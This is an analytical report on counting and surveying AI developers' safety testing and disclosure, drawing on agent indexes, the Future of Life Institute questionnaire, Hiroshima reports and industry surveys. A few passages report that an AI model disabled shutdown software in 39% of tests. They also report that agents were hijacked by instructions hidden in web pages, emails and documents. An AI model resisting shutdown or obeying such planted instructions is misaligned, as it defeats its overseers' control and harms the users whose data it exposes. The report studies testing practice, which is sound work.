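A researcher can record a "no" if a developer states that it commissioned no outside tests, but the practice is unknown if the developer's site never mentions them. If both cases had the same label, anyone who later used the data would have to treat them all as unknown and lose the confirmed absences, or treat them all as a "no" and accuse some companies wrongly. Staufer and colleagues also describe the distinction as a safeguard against people citing gaps in the index to misrepresent what an agent's developer does.

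Eight of the 45 fields for each agent concern safety, which makes 240 across the 30 agents. Of these, 135 (56%) were empty. Across all 1,350 fields, 227 were empty, so outside the safety category the rate was only about 8%. The developers described their products quite fully but left out safety information in particular.

The share of safety fields left empty was highest for business platforms, at 66%, compared with 60% for browser agents and 44% for chat applications.

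Only some of the eight fields are about safety tests, so the 135 blanks do not amount to 135 missing tests. The fields cover built-in safeguards, isolation from other systems, the types of risk evaluated, internal safety evaluations, third-party testing, benchmark performance, bug bounties and known incidents. A blank incident field may even be good news. Staufer and colleagues knew of incidents or reported security concerns for eight agents. If the incident field was blank for the other 22, leaving it out would give 113 blanks in 210, or 54%, close to the 56% for all eight fields.

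This oddity can matter more for a single company. The Chinese developer Moonshot and the agent Manus tied for last, each with information in one of the eight safety fields. Manus has known incidents, so its one filled field is presumably the record of those incidents.

The individual fields are more useful than the total for anyone interested in testing, and they give very different rates.

| What the public record contained | Agents, of 30 | Share |
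|---|---|---|
| A bug bounty or a way to report vulnerabilities | 18 | 60% |
| A safety framework, usually for the whole company | 15 | 50% |
| System cards on catastrophic risks, autonomy and misuse | 7 | 23% |
| Internal safety results | 5 | 17% |
| A system card specific to the agent | 4 | 13% |
| Documented third-party testing | 3 | 10% |

Half of leading agents come with a published safety framework, but only one in ten has documented outside testing. A journalist could accurately report either figure, but only the second counts work that somebody did, since a framework is a company's promise about its conduct.

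### Testing the agent or the model inside it

Most developers in the index build on someone else's model. Nearly all the agents run on the GPT, Claude or Gemini families, whose developers publish system cards. Staufer and colleagues told their coders not to count an evaluation of the model alone as an evaluation of the agent unless the agent's developer put it properly in context.

This rule affects the result more than any other. Without it, a researcher could credit almost every agent with the safety tests that OpenAI, Anthropic or Google had run on the underlying model. The rule reduces the number of agents credited with safety tests to four: ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. The three companies that develop them all make their own models.

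The argument for the rule is that an agent can do harm in ways that a model in a chat window cannot, because its behaviour also depends on its tools, memory and permissions. For example, in 2025 security researchers found that Perplexity's browser agent, Comet, could follow instructions hidden in a web page, and that specially made links could extract data from services the user had connected. A test of whether the model refuses to explain bomb-making wouldn't reveal either weakness. Staufer and colleagues found no safety evaluation specific to Comet, although Perplexity had published research on defending against this kind of attack.

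A test of the model is still evidence about the agent. If the model readily helps with a biological weapon, an agent built on it probably will too, unless the developer has added safeguards. A company that chose a well-tested model and reported that model's results has done more than one that chose an untested model, and a rule that leaves the entry blank for both companies hides the difference. Separate columns for tests of the model and tests of the finished agent would avoid this.

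The rule also leaves room for disagreement about borderline cases, and the index itself counts them in two ways. Claude Code is one of the four agents that the main findings count as having their own card, but its entry refers to a section on agentic misuse in the system card for Claude Opus 4.5, which is a model. In a case study later in the paper, Staufer and colleagues say that only two systems have a dedicated card, ChatGPT Agent and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. Counting only those two would lower the rate from 13% to 7%.

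Third-party testing raises the same difficulty. The paper lists Claude, ChatGPT and Codex as the three agents with documented third-party tests. It leaves out Claude Code, although the third-party field in that agent's entry cites a red-teaming benchmark from the security firm Gray Swan, again reported in the model's card. One such judgement matters little in a data set of 1,350 fields, but when only three or four agents count as tested, it changes the rate by several percentage points.

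### Checking the coding

Seven of the paper's authors did the coding. Each filled in one group of fields for every agent, so the same person judged third-party testing at OpenAI and at HubSpot. This helps with consistency because each coder applies the same strictness to every agent. At least one other person reviewed each entry, and the reviewers disagreed with 37 of the 1,350, or 2.7%. The coders settled these by discussion. They then had an AI model search the web for possible errors, and people reviewed its suggestions.

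A disagreement rate of 2.7% is reassuring, but less so than it sounds, because most fields record plain facts, such as a release date or a company's place of incorporation, on which two careful people will rarely differ. The paper doesn't break down the 37 disagreements by category. If all of them were in the 240 safety fields, the rate there would be 15%. Reviewing a colleague's entry is also an easier test than coding the same documents without seeing it. Independent coding is worth the extra work for a count that depends on a few hard judgements, at least for the fields on testing.

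Staufer and colleagues then wrote to the companies and gave them four weeks to correct their entries. By publication, 23% had responded in some way, but the developers of only four of the 30 agents had sent substantive comments. The previous year's index had a higher response rate, which the researchers attributed to the inclusion of agents from academic groups, who tended to reply.

A lack of corrections from a company doesn't confirm that its entry is right. A company with good test results has a reason to point them out, but a message from a university research group may never reach the person who knows about testing, and the company's lawyers may prefer that nobody reply. Inviting corrections is still worthwhile because the company may produce a document that the search missed. If the company doesn't reply, the entry stays "none found".

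### Scoring companies against a promise

Public disclosures can also be graded instead of coded yes or no. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored sixteen companies that had made a set of voluntary promises to the US government from 2023 onwards. One promise was to carry out internal and external red-teaming of their models. The researchers turned the promises into a detailed rubric and applied it to what each company had publicly disclosed. Overall scores ranged from 13% to 83%, with OpenAI scoring highest.

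Scoring companies against their own promises has the advantage of using a standard they have already accepted, but the promises were vague. The one on red-teaming listed broad areas, such as misuse and national security, without setting a minimum number of testers or a minimum length for the work. The scorers had to decide what counted as keeping the promise, and a company could reasonably object that it had lost marks for something it never promised to do.

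The 83% figure also combines red-teaming with other promises, so it isn't a rate of testing. One of those promises was to protect the models' weights from theft, on which 11 of the 16 companies scored zero. A company might do a good deal to guard its weights but keep the details private because they could help thieves.

### Tests that leave no trace in a developer's documents

Some testing of Chinese models certainly doesn't appear in their developers' documents. In July 2025 the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT) released evaluations of 15 models: nine from Alibaba's Qwen family, four from Zhipu's GLM family and two from DeepSeek. ChinAI reports that CAICT rated one model as a controllable risk, three as low risk and nine as medium risk. The SemiAnalysis review includes all three developers (Zhipu now calls itself Z.ai).

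CAICT doesn't name the models in most of its reported results, so researchers generally can't match a rating to a release, and a count that requires a named model excludes these results. If all 15 models were among the 857 and none was among the 31 with published results, adding them would bring the total to 46, or 5.4%. The anonymised tests show that the disclosure rate understates testing, but the rate would still be low with these models included.

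Filings with the Chinese government may account for much more testing. Companies that offer AI services to the Chinese public register them with the authorities, and ChinaTalk's *Making Money in Chinese AI Safety* counts more than 6,000 filings, including 67 products and algorithms from Alibaba and three from DeepSeek. The core requirements include a safety assessment report of over 100 pages and a list of at least 10,000 blocked keywords. The authorities also expect the model to give acceptable answers to sensitive test questions, which are reportedly drawn from a bank of 20,000 to 70,000.

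This is safety testing in the broad sense, since the 31 risk categories include violence and discrimination. But they also include political sensitivity, and a company could pass without checking whether its model helps people make pathogens. The filings are therefore strong evidence that the big Chinese developers do some testing, but poor evidence about whether they test for dangerous capabilities. A search of model cards and technical reports would miss this work unless the developer also published the results there.

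A count based on developers' own documents can also leave out tests by outsiders, even when the results are public and name the model. In October 2026 the Beijing group Fangcun AI ran 34 evaluations on DeepSeek V4.1 Flash-1017, using the same public access as any customer and taking no money from DeepSeek. The Straits Times' *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* reports that when the model was warned that shutdown was near, it disabled the shutdown software in 39% of tests. The rate was 2% when the testers explicitly told it to allow shutdown. These results don't appear in any DeepSeek document.

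Tests run by someone other than the developer should count toward the number of models tested, but not toward the amount of testing developers do. CAISI kept the two apart in its report on Z.ai's GLM-5.2. It noted that Z.ai had reported no results on agent security, then gave its own results on how often hidden instructions in emails, calendar entries and documents could hijack the model.

### What a developer's silence is worth

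Developers can reply to counts like these that a company may have run tests it never wrote about, and that some results are too dangerous to publish.

The argument over whether developers run safety tests they don't report has mostly been about DeepSeek. When the company released its V3.2 model, Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek* pointed out that the system card mentioned no safety evaluations before release. The newsletter conceded that DeepSeek might have run some privately and that outsiders couldn't know, but it also wrote of the company's "apparent negligence", which assumes that it hadn't. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk*, a post on the forum LessWrong, mentions an anonymous source who claimed that DeepSeek does test for dangerous capabilities before a release but doesn't disclose it. The post's writer put the chance that DeepSeek runs state-of-the-art tests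 of this kind at less than one in five. That estimate doesn't cover simpler tests, and one person's estimate and an anonymous claim are both weak evidence.

The disclosure rate is the share of releases that the developer tested, multiplied by the share of tested releases for which it published a result. SemiAnalysis measured a disclosure rate of 3.6%. If developers published results for half of the models they tested, they tested about 7% of releases. If they published for one in ten, they tested 36%. If they published for about one in 28, they could have tested every model. The disclosure rate alone isn't enough to tell which of these is true.

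By the same reasoning, silence is stronger evidence that a model wasn't tested when its developer usually publishes after testing. If a release had a 50% chance of being tested and its developer publishes 90% of the time after testing, silence lowers that chance to about 9%. If the developer publishes only 10% of the time, silence lowers it to about 47%. A missing system card is therefore a warning sign from a company that has published one with every previous flagship, but weak evidence from a company that seldom publishes. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Report Summer 2025* (2025) observes that norms of sharing information are far less prominent in Chinese corporate culture, which is a reason to read less into silence from the companies in the SemiAnalysis review.

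Companies' silence about their tests may still be harmful, because a buyer or a foreign regulator can't rely on a test that nobody outside the company has heard of, whatever it found. Arab 48 describes the review as a measure of what an outside reader can verify, and the reply is unconvincing on that question.

The second reply is partly right. A list of working jailbreaks helps people who want to use them, and a detailed account of where a model succeeded in planning a biological attack could do more harm. Anthropic gave this reason for keeping its national security findings on Claude 2 private.

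But the danger usually comes from the details, which the counts don't require. SemiAnalysis would have accepted a substantive conclusion without any numbers. A developer could say that it had tested a named model for help with biological weapons and found no serious assistance, without publishing the questions or answers. If it had found serious assistance, it might hesitate to say so, particularly if anyone could download the model. That concern applies to only a few of the subjects on SemiAnalysis's list, though. Publishing a toxicity score or the rate at which a model refuses plainly harmful requests gives an attacker very little help.

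The agents in the index also count against secrecy as a general explanation. Nine of the 30 had published capability benchmark results, but Staufer and colleagues found that developers often disclosed no safety evaluations for these same agents. The developers evidently had time to run tests and write them up. Staufer and colleagues see this as a weaker form of "safety-washing", in which companies publish high-level principles and disclose evidence selectively. Cost or a lack of customer interest could produce the same pattern. The danger of publishing could not explain most of it, because 23 of the 30 agents had no information on third-party testing at all, and naming an outside tester is not dangerous.

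## Asking the leading developers

A developer's documents can leave out tests that the company ran, so some researchers ask the companies directly. On 20 April 2026 the Future of Life Institute emailed a questionnaire to nine developers for its *AI Safety Index*: Alibaba Cloud, Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google DeepMind, Meta, Mistral, OpenAI, xAI and Z.ai. It chose them mainly for their models' capability, and included at least one company each from North America, Europe and Asia. The nine don't represent the industry as a whole, so the results can't be extended to smaller developers.

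The questionnaire has 35 questions: 16 on whistleblowing, seven on external testing, three on the companies' internal use of their own models, and nine on safety practices and teams. (Its introduction gives the total as 34, probably because the Institute added a question on external testing without updating the count.) Most questions offer fixed options with room to explain. Companies could skip any question and knew the Institute would publish their replies in full.

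The survey has no general question about whether a company tests its own models. The Institute relies on system cards and other documents for that information. The replies can therefore provide a figure for external testing, but not for safety testing as a whole.

Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and Z.ai replied, a response rate of 56%.

### From replies to grades

The index's seven expert reviewers received the replies along with the public evidence. They graded each company from A to F in six domains, such as risk assessment and governance, though not every reviewer graded every domain. External testing before release is one of six indicators for risk assessment. The Institute didn't weight the indicators, so each reviewer decided how much each one mattered. The Institute then averaged the reviewers' grades in each domain, and averaged the six domain grades to get an overall grade.

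If every indicator in a domain had equal weight, external testing would make up one thirty-sixth of a company's overall grade, or just under 3%. Even the risk assessment grade is a poor guide to how much external testing a company arranges. Meta named eight outside organisations and got a D+, while Anthropic named one and got a C+. The reviewers also judged other things, including the companies' own dangerous-capability evaluations and bug bounties. The grades are opinions about quality, so they can't be converted into a share of companies or models tested.

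Replying to the survey can also raise a company's grade, because taking part is an indicator in the information-sharing domain. All four companies that did not reply got an overall D− or F. Those grades are not separate evidence that the companies test less, because not replying may have helped lower them.

### Four of five, or four of nine

The Institute asked whether each company had commissioned any independent organisation to test its model before public release. The tests had to cover the dangerous capabilities or tendencies that the company treated as priorities. The question defined "independent" as having "no financial/governance ties to your company". OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta answered yes, and Z.ai answered no.

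Of the five companies that replied, four (80%) had commissioned such tests. The rate for all nine companies could be anywhere from 44% (four of nine), if none of the four companies that didn't reply had commissioned them, to 89% (eight of nine), if all four had.

The 80% is close to the top of that range. It would be roughly right for all nine companies if three of the four that didn't reply had commissioned tests. But those four may well be less likely to have done so than the companies that replied, because a company with a good answer has a reason to give it, especially when replying earns credit. The Institute also found no public mention of outside testing before release for Alibaba, DeepSeek or Mistral, and xAI's system card did not specify any. That is weak evidence, though, and a company may ignore the questionnaire for reasons unrelated to testing.

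The range between these bounds, four ninths or about 44 percentage points, comes entirely from four companies' missing answers. A reliable answer from any one of them would narrow it by about 11 points. An opinion poll's margin of error allows for chance in who is sampled, but the Institute approached every company on its list, so these bounds involve no sampling error. They do depend on the five replies being accurate, and several of those are open to question.

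### Applying the definition of independence

Companies that said yes had to name their testers, and a follow-up question covered the testers' ties to the company. OpenAI gave the fullest answer, reporting no financial ties, governance ties or material commercial dependency for three organisations: the US government's CAISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. METR had early access to GPT-5.5 but chose not to evaluate it directly, citing limited capacity and other work with OpenAI. The two government bodies are still enough, because the question requires only one independent tester.

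OpenAI described three other testers, Apollo Research, Irregular and SecureBio, only as having no governance ties to it. It also named Gray Swan and FAR.AI as jailbreak testers but didn't describe their ties.

Google DeepMind named Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis, and said it pays outside testers. If payment counts as a financial tie, the company should have answered no, unless one of the three worked unpaid.

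Meta named eight organisations and left the question on ties blank. The first, Scale AI, is a data company in which Meta took a large stake in 2025, so it clearly fails the definition. One of the other seven might meet it, but some are commercial firms, such as the consultancy Deloitte, and presumably charged for their work. Some of the eight may not have tested the model, because Meta described the work of four of them as including threat modelling, experimental design and help with interpreting results, as well as testing.

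Anthropic named only the UK institute and did not answer the question about ties. OpenAI reported no ties to the same institute, and a government body is unlikely to have a financial interest in Anthropic, but Anthropic did not confirm that the institute has none.

Under the strict definition, then, OpenAI is the only confirmed yes. Google DeepMind joins Z.ai as a no, while Anthropic and Meta are unknown.

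| Rule for counting a company | Of the five that replied | Of all nine |
|---|---|---|
| It answered yes | 4 (80%) | 44% to 89% |
| At least one tester has no ties | 1 to 3 (20% to 60%) | 11% to 78% |
| The same, accepting the UK institute as independent of Anthropic | 2 to 3 (40% to 60%) | 22% to 78% |
| None of its testers has ties | 0 to 1 (0% to 20%) | 0% to 56% |

The last rule is stricter than the Institute's question, and a company could improve its result by dropping some of its testers. OpenAI would fail the rule because it used other testers as well as the government bodies, while Anthropic could pass because it named only one.

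The strict count also exposes a problem with the question. Almost no company could answer yes on a literal reading, because companies usually pay the organisations they commission, and payment creates a financial tie. Government institutes have no such tie, but it is a stretch to say that a company "commissions" them. The four companies seem to have answered the more sensible question of whether outsiders tested the model before release.

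### Whether payment makes a tester less independent

OpenAI and Google DeepMind both argue that paying testers need not bias the results. OpenAI says that it offers to pay all its outside assessors, that some decline, and that no payment depends on what they find. It also gives them free credits for its models, which it doesn't consider a financial incentive because they are used mainly for the tests. Google DeepMind says that testers deserve fair pay for their time and that their pay doesn't depend on their conclusions. It also says that it checks each tester's independence before hiring them, including how they are governed and any commercial dependency.

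There is also a practical case for paying testers, because testing a frontier model takes specialists and time. If payment disqualified a tester, only governments and nonprofits with other funding could do the work. Their capacity is limited, as METR showed when it decided not to evaluate GPT-5.5 directly.

An Illinois law on audits of AI developers makes a similar distinction. According to the Future of Life Institute's summary, it allows a developer to pay its auditor as long as the payment doesn't depend on the outcome, but it bars the audit if either party has a financial interest in the other. By that standard, Google DeepMind's fees would be acceptable, but Meta's stake in Scale AI would not.

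The companies' argument is weaker on repeat business. Even if the fee doesn't depend on the findings, a tester that embarrasses a client may not get another contract. The companies' lists of testers suggest that there are few clients. Apollo Research appears on the lists of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, and SecureBio and Irregular appear on two. The survey contains no evidence that this pressure has changed a finding, but it is still a good reason to ask about commercial dependency separately from payment, as the Institute now does.

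Unpaid testers can also depend on the developer, because it controls their access to an unreleased model and often what they may publish. Testers need OpenAI's approval to publish results from pre-release testing. OpenAI points out that METR reported changing none of its conclusions after one such review. Anthropic lets its testers publish after a review in which it can remove material. Google DeepMind publishes its own summaries of testers' findings and has the final say over the summaries' content.

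For its indicator on external testing, the Institute defines independence more broadly than in its survey question, considering a tester's affiliation, freedom to choose methods, access to the model and freedom to publish. These criteria are a better guide than payment alone, because a paid laboratory that can publish everything may tell the public more than an unpaid one whose findings stay private. Ownership is a more serious problem than payment, because a developer that owns part of its tester has an interest in the tester's business as well as in the result. A count should therefore exclude testers in which the developer holds a stake, but include paid ones and mark them as paid.

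### What changed between editions

The Institute added the question on ties in 2026 so that it could cover the full range of outside testing and assess independence separately. Before then, a company with only paid testers had to either answer no and leave their work out, or answer yes and stretch the definition. In replies that the Future of Life Institute (2025) published in summer 2025, OpenAI answered yes and added that it had paid some private consultants.

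The new question only partly solves the problem, because the main question still defines independent testers as having no ties to the company. A company that follows this definition and uses only paid testers would answer no, and the form would then skip the question meant to record those testers. It would be better to ask first whether any outsider tested the model, and then whether they had ties to the company.

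xAI's absence in 2026 makes it harder to compare the results over time. The company answered no in summer 2025. The Future of Life Institute's grading sheet for winter 2025 then records a yes, without the names of any testers. In summer 2026 xAI did not reply. Carrying its last answer forward would raise the 2026 rate to five in six, or 83%, but the answer had changed within months and concerned an earlier model, Grok 4. It is safer to leave xAI as unknown.

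*AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025), the Institute's announcement, reports five replies to the winter survey as well, but that edition covered eight companies. The grading sheet describes outside testing at all five companies that replied, so the rate among those replying fell from 100% to 80% in about half a year. However, xAI replied only in the winter and Meta only in the summer. Among the four companies that replied both times, the rate fell from four in four to three in four, and Z.ai was the only one that changed. The bounds are 63% to 100% for the winter and 44% to 89% for the summer, which overlap so much that the true rate could have risen, fallen or stayed the same.

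Even Z.ai's change from yes to no may not reflect a change in practice. In summer 2025 it ticked yes, but commented that it intended to share its model with outside organisations. In the winter it cited work with CAICT, the Chinese state-affiliated institute, on "general safety issues", which may not have included dangerous capabilities. Its no in 2026 could mean that it stopped using outside testers, or that someone read the question more strictly.

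It is also unclear which model Z.ai's answer was about. The Institute asked about each company's most capable publicly deployed model, but the list beside the question gave the models from the winter edition, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Z.ai's GLM-4.6. It left out Mistral, which joined the index in 2026. The other companies that specified a model described newer ones, such as GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7. The Institute filed Z.ai's answer under GLM-5 in its grading sheet. If Z.ai was instead answering about GLM-4.6, it denied outside tests of the model for which it had reported CAICT's work a few months earlier.

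### How the form shapes the answers

Companies have a reason to give flattering answers, since the Institute publishes their replies under their names and shows them to the graders. Many questions also list their options from the weakest practice to the strongest, so anyone can see which answer looks best.

The replies include some unflattering admissions. Z.ai reported no outside testing. OpenAI said outsiders finished testing its model only after staff across the company had begun using it. It also said it had not trained GPT-5.5 to excel at dangerous tasks, which is a way to find out how much harm a model could do if someone modified it. OpenAI argued that this test was unnecessary for a model whose weights it keeps private. Companies seem willing to answer no to a specific question, but a vague term such as "independent" gives them more room to choose a favourable reading.

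Companies can also underreport the testing of their models. In the survey, Anthropic mentioned only the UK institute's cybersecurity tests, although its system card reports that the institute also examined whether the model might act against its developer's or users' intentions. The person who filled in the survey may simply have kept the answer short.

Compound questions cause a different problem. To answer yes to the external-testing question, a company must have commissioned the work, used an organisation without ties to it, tested the right model, looked for the dangers it considers most important, and done so before release. A no could mean that any of these conditions failed, so a company whose outside testers started a week after release would give the same answer as one that had never used any. Companies can also answer yes for quite different tests, since each decides which dangers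 matter most.

Some of the follow-up questions record only the best case. Companies had to select the highest level of access they gave any outside tester and the longest time any tester had. Suppose Fenwick gives one specialist a version of its model without safety filters for four weeks, and gives nine others the ordinary chat window for two days. Harrow gives all ten of its testers the unfiltered version for two and a half weeks. On the form, Fenwick matches Harrow on access and beats it on time, although nine of its ten testers could do very little. The highest access and the longest time may also come from different testers. Asking for the access and time given to each tester would avoid these problems but would make the form longer.

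Ticked boxes can misrepresent companies that answer in their own words. One question listed five measures for responding to an AI emergency, such as being able to withdraw a model quickly. Z.ai ticked all five, while OpenAI and Anthropic chose "other" and wrote a description or supplied links. A tally of the five measures would give Z.ai five and the other two companies none, even though OpenAI described withdrawing a model update the year before. OpenAI also pointed out in its reply that when it used the text field to describe its testers' ties, the form automatically selected the option for "other" dependencies.

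Skipped questions further limit the evidence. The survey's overall response rate was 56%. Of the four companies that reported outside testing, only OpenAI and Google DeepMind answered the question that matters most for independence, which was about their ties to the testers.

### The Hiroshima reports

More organisations have described their testing in a questionnaire created by the G7, a group of seven large industrial democracies. The questionnaire is part of the Hiroshima AI Process, which the G7 launched in 2023, and asks organisations how they follow a voluntary code of conduct for advanced AI. The OECD, an intergovernmental body that works on economic policy, runs the questionnaire and publishes the answers. Its *How are AI developers managing risks?*, published in September 2025, analysed answers from 20 organisations. Another five had responded by the end of that year.

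This group was much more varied than the nine companies in the index. *The HAIP Reporting Framework* (Bogen, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) examined the first 24 reports and counted nine from Japan and seven from the United States. Eighteen came from organisations with at least 250 employees and three from organisations with fewer than ten. The participants included telecoms companies, consultancies and data providers, and the OECD also lists a preparatory school in South Korea. Of the nine developers in the index, only Anthropic, Google and OpenAI took part in the first round.

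Participation was open and voluntary, so there was no fixed list of organisations that should have replied, and without one nobody can work out a response rate or bounds. The closest figure to a response rate is for the 17 organisations that helped to develop the questionnaire. Bogen and colleagues found that fewer than half of them submitted a report.

The questionnaire's format makes it hard to count testing even among the organisations that responded. In the first version, the OECD's *Reporting framework for the Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct*, nearly every answer is free text. Only one question is marked for a yes or no answer, and it is about the use of incident reports. The item on testing is worded as an instruction to describe how the organisation tests, with red-teaming as an example, so there is no preceding question about whether it tests at all. Another item has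 a single box for two questions, whether the organisation uses independent outside experts to assess risks and whether third parties can report problems to it. An organisation could write "yes, through our reporting page" and leave the part about experts unanswered.

A researcher could learn little from a typical answer. For example, OpenAI writes in its *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0* that its evaluation methods "include internal testing, red teaming, and external collaborations". A researcher could record that OpenAI works with outsiders, but the answer names no model or tester and describes no financial ties, although OpenAI gave the Future of Life Institute details of all three.

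Bogen and colleagues found that the reports ranged from 9 to 60 pages. Thirteen organisations described company-wide practice, ten combined that with details of specific models, and one focused on a model. The researchers found that organisations described red-teaming and safety evaluations but rarely gave figures for the results. Most also did not separate what they already did from what they planned or were trying out. The OECD's own summary of the findings, *G7 AI transparency reporting*, says that "many" organisations use methods such as red-teaming, without giving a number. The OECD publishes the organisations' reports without checking their content.

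Free-text questions can suit a wider range of companies and bring out things the form's designers didn't anticipate. A telecoms company that uses other firms' models, for example, would struggle with options written for OpenAI. In the Institute's survey, the most useful evidence on testers' ties came from what OpenAI wrote in a text box. The best design for measuring testing is probably a few fixed questions, each on one point, followed by room to explain. Bogen and colleagues recommended a similar mix, and organisations in the first round asked for structured options and a shared glossary.

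Those organisations also strongly opposed ranking the reports, arguing that it could punish honesty and discourage participation. The Institute's survey, which ranks companies, offers mixed evidence on participation. xAI stopped replying in 2026, but nothing shows that the ranking was the reason. Meta replied for the summer edition after getting a D in the winter one.

In May 2026 the OECD launched a second version of the Hiroshima questionnaire. OECD (2026) describes it as simpler and more structured, with different questions for organisations that develop models, build applications or use them. More than 50 organisations, including Mistral, promised to complete it, but Mistral's report was not among the 35 that the OECD published between October and 19 November. At least 15 of the 25 organisations from the first round had reported again by then. Ten of the 35 reports came from France, which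 had none in the first round. Much of any change between the rounds in the share of organisations describing outside tests could therefore come from who chose to report.

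## Surveying the wider industry

The Future of Life Institute wrote to nine companies and could identify the four that hadn't replied. Thousands of other firms build AI features on models from OpenAI, Google or Anthropic, and nobody has a complete list of them. Few of these firms are likely to publish anything like a system card, so surveys are the main evidence of how much they test. The share of respondents reporting some kind of testing ranges from 14% to more than 80%, depending on the survey.

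Marlow, an invented travel agency, pays a contractor to put Fenwick's chat model on its website, with instructions to discuss only holidays. Marlow and the contractor are both developers in the sense that they offer a product built on AI. A hotel chain whose staff draft emails with a chatbot is not a developer in this sense, but many surveys would record it as a company that uses AI.

### Finding firms that build anything

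Official business surveys have the most careful samples. In the spring of 2025, researchers for the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) telephoned 3,500 private firms with at least five employees. They drew the firms from a commercial database, called extra firms in sectors likely to use AI, and weighted the answers to match the real mix of firm sizes and sectors (DSIT, *AI Adoption Research*, 2026).

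Only 16% of firms were using AI, and few developed it in-house. The sample contained 645 firms that had adopted AI tools. If one in ten of those had built an AI feature, the 3,500 interviews would have included about 65 developers. With 65 firms, the estimated share that test their AI has a margin of error of about 12 percentage points.

DSIT also asked AI users how much people oversee the output, and 84% reported at least some human input or checking. This checking is useful, but it isn't the same as testing the AI system, because an employee who rereads a chatbot's email before sending it checks only that email.

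Even the share of firms that use AI is uncertain. According to The Next Web's *UK businesses have tripled their AI adoption* (2026), the Office for National Statistics estimates it at 35% of firms with ten or more employees, over twice DSIT's figure. The ONS estimate is more recent and covers larger firms, which probably explains part of the gap.

A pilot can show how many of the firms called are likely to be ineligible. Before the 350 interviews for DSIT's *AI cyber security survey* in 2024, researchers held 20 trial interviews, which gave them an early idea of how many businesses would be excluded because they neither used AI nor were considering it. Most surveys that mention red-teaming avoid the expense of calling ineligible firms by recruiting people online or through the sponsor's contacts, so nobody knows what share of the industry the respondents represent.

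### Whether the respondent would know

*Guardrails versus Gatekeepers* (Smith, Luka and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 303 people in product management, recruited through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Respondents ticked the responsible AI practices they had adopted. Adversarial testing or red-teaming was the least common, ticked by 14.2%.

That figure is a share of people, not firms. Ten product managers at a company with its own red team could all honestly leave the box empty. In separate interviews, Smith and colleagues found that some product managers, usually at larger organisations, believed other teams were handling responsible use. If asked about the company instead of their own work, such a manager might tick the box without knowing whether anyone had run a test.

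Executives see more of the company but may be further from the testing. *Responsible AI in the Global Context* (Reuel, Connolly and colleagues, 2024) surveyed senior executives at 1,000 companies with annual revenue of at least $500 million. The researchers, from Stanford University and the consultancy Accenture, excluded anyone with no view of the company's decisions on responsible AI. Those who remained might still have known more about their company's rules than about what its testers did. The answer scale for safety measures had no "don't know", so anyone unsure had to guess or skip the question. The researchers acknowledge that some respondents may have given answers that made their companies look good.

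DSIT's interviewers asked for the person responsible for technology and confirmed that this person knew the firm's technology well. At Marlow, even that person might not know whether the contractor had tried to make the chatbot misbehave.

Respondents also need to understand the question. Before DSIT's *UK Business Data Survey 2026* (2026), which has a new section on AI, researchers tested whether people understood the new and revised questions. The term "AI red-teaming" would need such a test because it could be read as using AI to help with attacks rather than attacking an AI system. SANS Institute's *SEC536* (2026) reports that 61% of security practitioners use AI in red-team work in the first sense, so a security manager could answer yes even if their team has never attacked an AI system.

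### What the surveys asked

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual review of AI, includes a survey of business leaders outside China that the Index conducted with the consultancy McKinsey. The survey reports no figure for red-teaming. Its headline result is that the share of organisations with no responsible AI (RAI) policies fell from 24% in 2024 to 11% in 2025. That figure comes from a question about the effects of such policies, which included "Have not implemented RAI policies" as an answer. Asked which risks their organisations actively mitigated, 71% of respondents named inaccuracy, which a firm could mitigate by telling staff to check a chatbot's answers.

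PwC (2024), another consultancy, asked US executives about 11 capabilities, including "model testing". At least 80% reported some progress on each, and 11% had fully implemented them. Model testing could include checking a sales forecast for accuracy, so these figures don't measure safety testing specifically.

Applause, a company that sells software testing, asked about red teaming by name in its 2025 survey of more than 4,400 developers, quality-assurance staff and consumers. Applause (2025) reports that 33% of respondents used "red teaming, or adversarial testing". The release doesn't give the number who answered that question. Consumers presumably didn't answer it, but the 33% may include software professionals whose employers weren't developing AI. About 72% of the professionals worked at organisations developing AI. If the 33% is a share of all the professionals, and nobody at the other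 organisations red-teamed, the rate among those at organisations developing AI would be about 46%.

A year later, Applause asked a different question: "Who primarily performs red teaming or safety evaluations for your AI features?" This combines two activities and is about who does them rather than whether anyone does. Applause's *The State of Digital Quality in Testing AI 2026* (2026) reports that 607 people answered, compared with 1,215 for a question about testing techniques in general. The report doesn't explain why fewer people answered, and some may have skipped the question, so these figures don't establish that half of the teams red-team.

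The AI Alliance, a group of companies, universities and nonprofits that supports open-source AI, surveyed its members about 2024 and received 110 responses. The Alliance had a membership list to work from, but the respondents weren't representative of it. About half came from large companies, which made up only 19% of members. Spisak, Greco and colleagues report that members most wanted better safety evaluations, followed by automated red-teaming. This doesn't show how much red-teaming members do, because a firm might want automated red-teaming whether it currently does the work by hand or not at all.

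Reuel and colleagues published their whole questionnaire, which has several items about the same activity. An item on reliability describes red-teaming as evaluating models or systems for vulnerabilities or harmful behaviour, a loose definition because it requires no adversary. Other items cover testing for potential misuse, cybersecurity checks "e.g., adversarial testing", and risk-focused testing with red-teaming as an example. A company that did only one kind of test could answer yes to several of these items.

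Only the 45% of companies that had named reliability as a relevant risk were asked the reliability question. If 225 of those roughly 450 companies fully applied the measure, that would be 50% of those asked but 22.5% of the sample. The researchers also excluded companies that saw no AI risks and expected no AI regulation, which probably raised the rates.

| Survey | Question or item | Red-teaming | Policy or practice | Result |
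|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford HAI and McKinsey, 2025 | Effects of responsible AI policies; risks "actively mitigated" | Not named in the reported results | Policy, and mitigation of any kind | 11% have no policies; 71% mitigate inaccuracy |
| PwC, 2024 | Progress on "model testing", one of 11 capabilities | Not named | Progress towards a practice | At least 80% report some progress |
| Applause, 2025 | Use of "red teaming, or adversarial testing" | Named, with a synonym | Practice | 33% |
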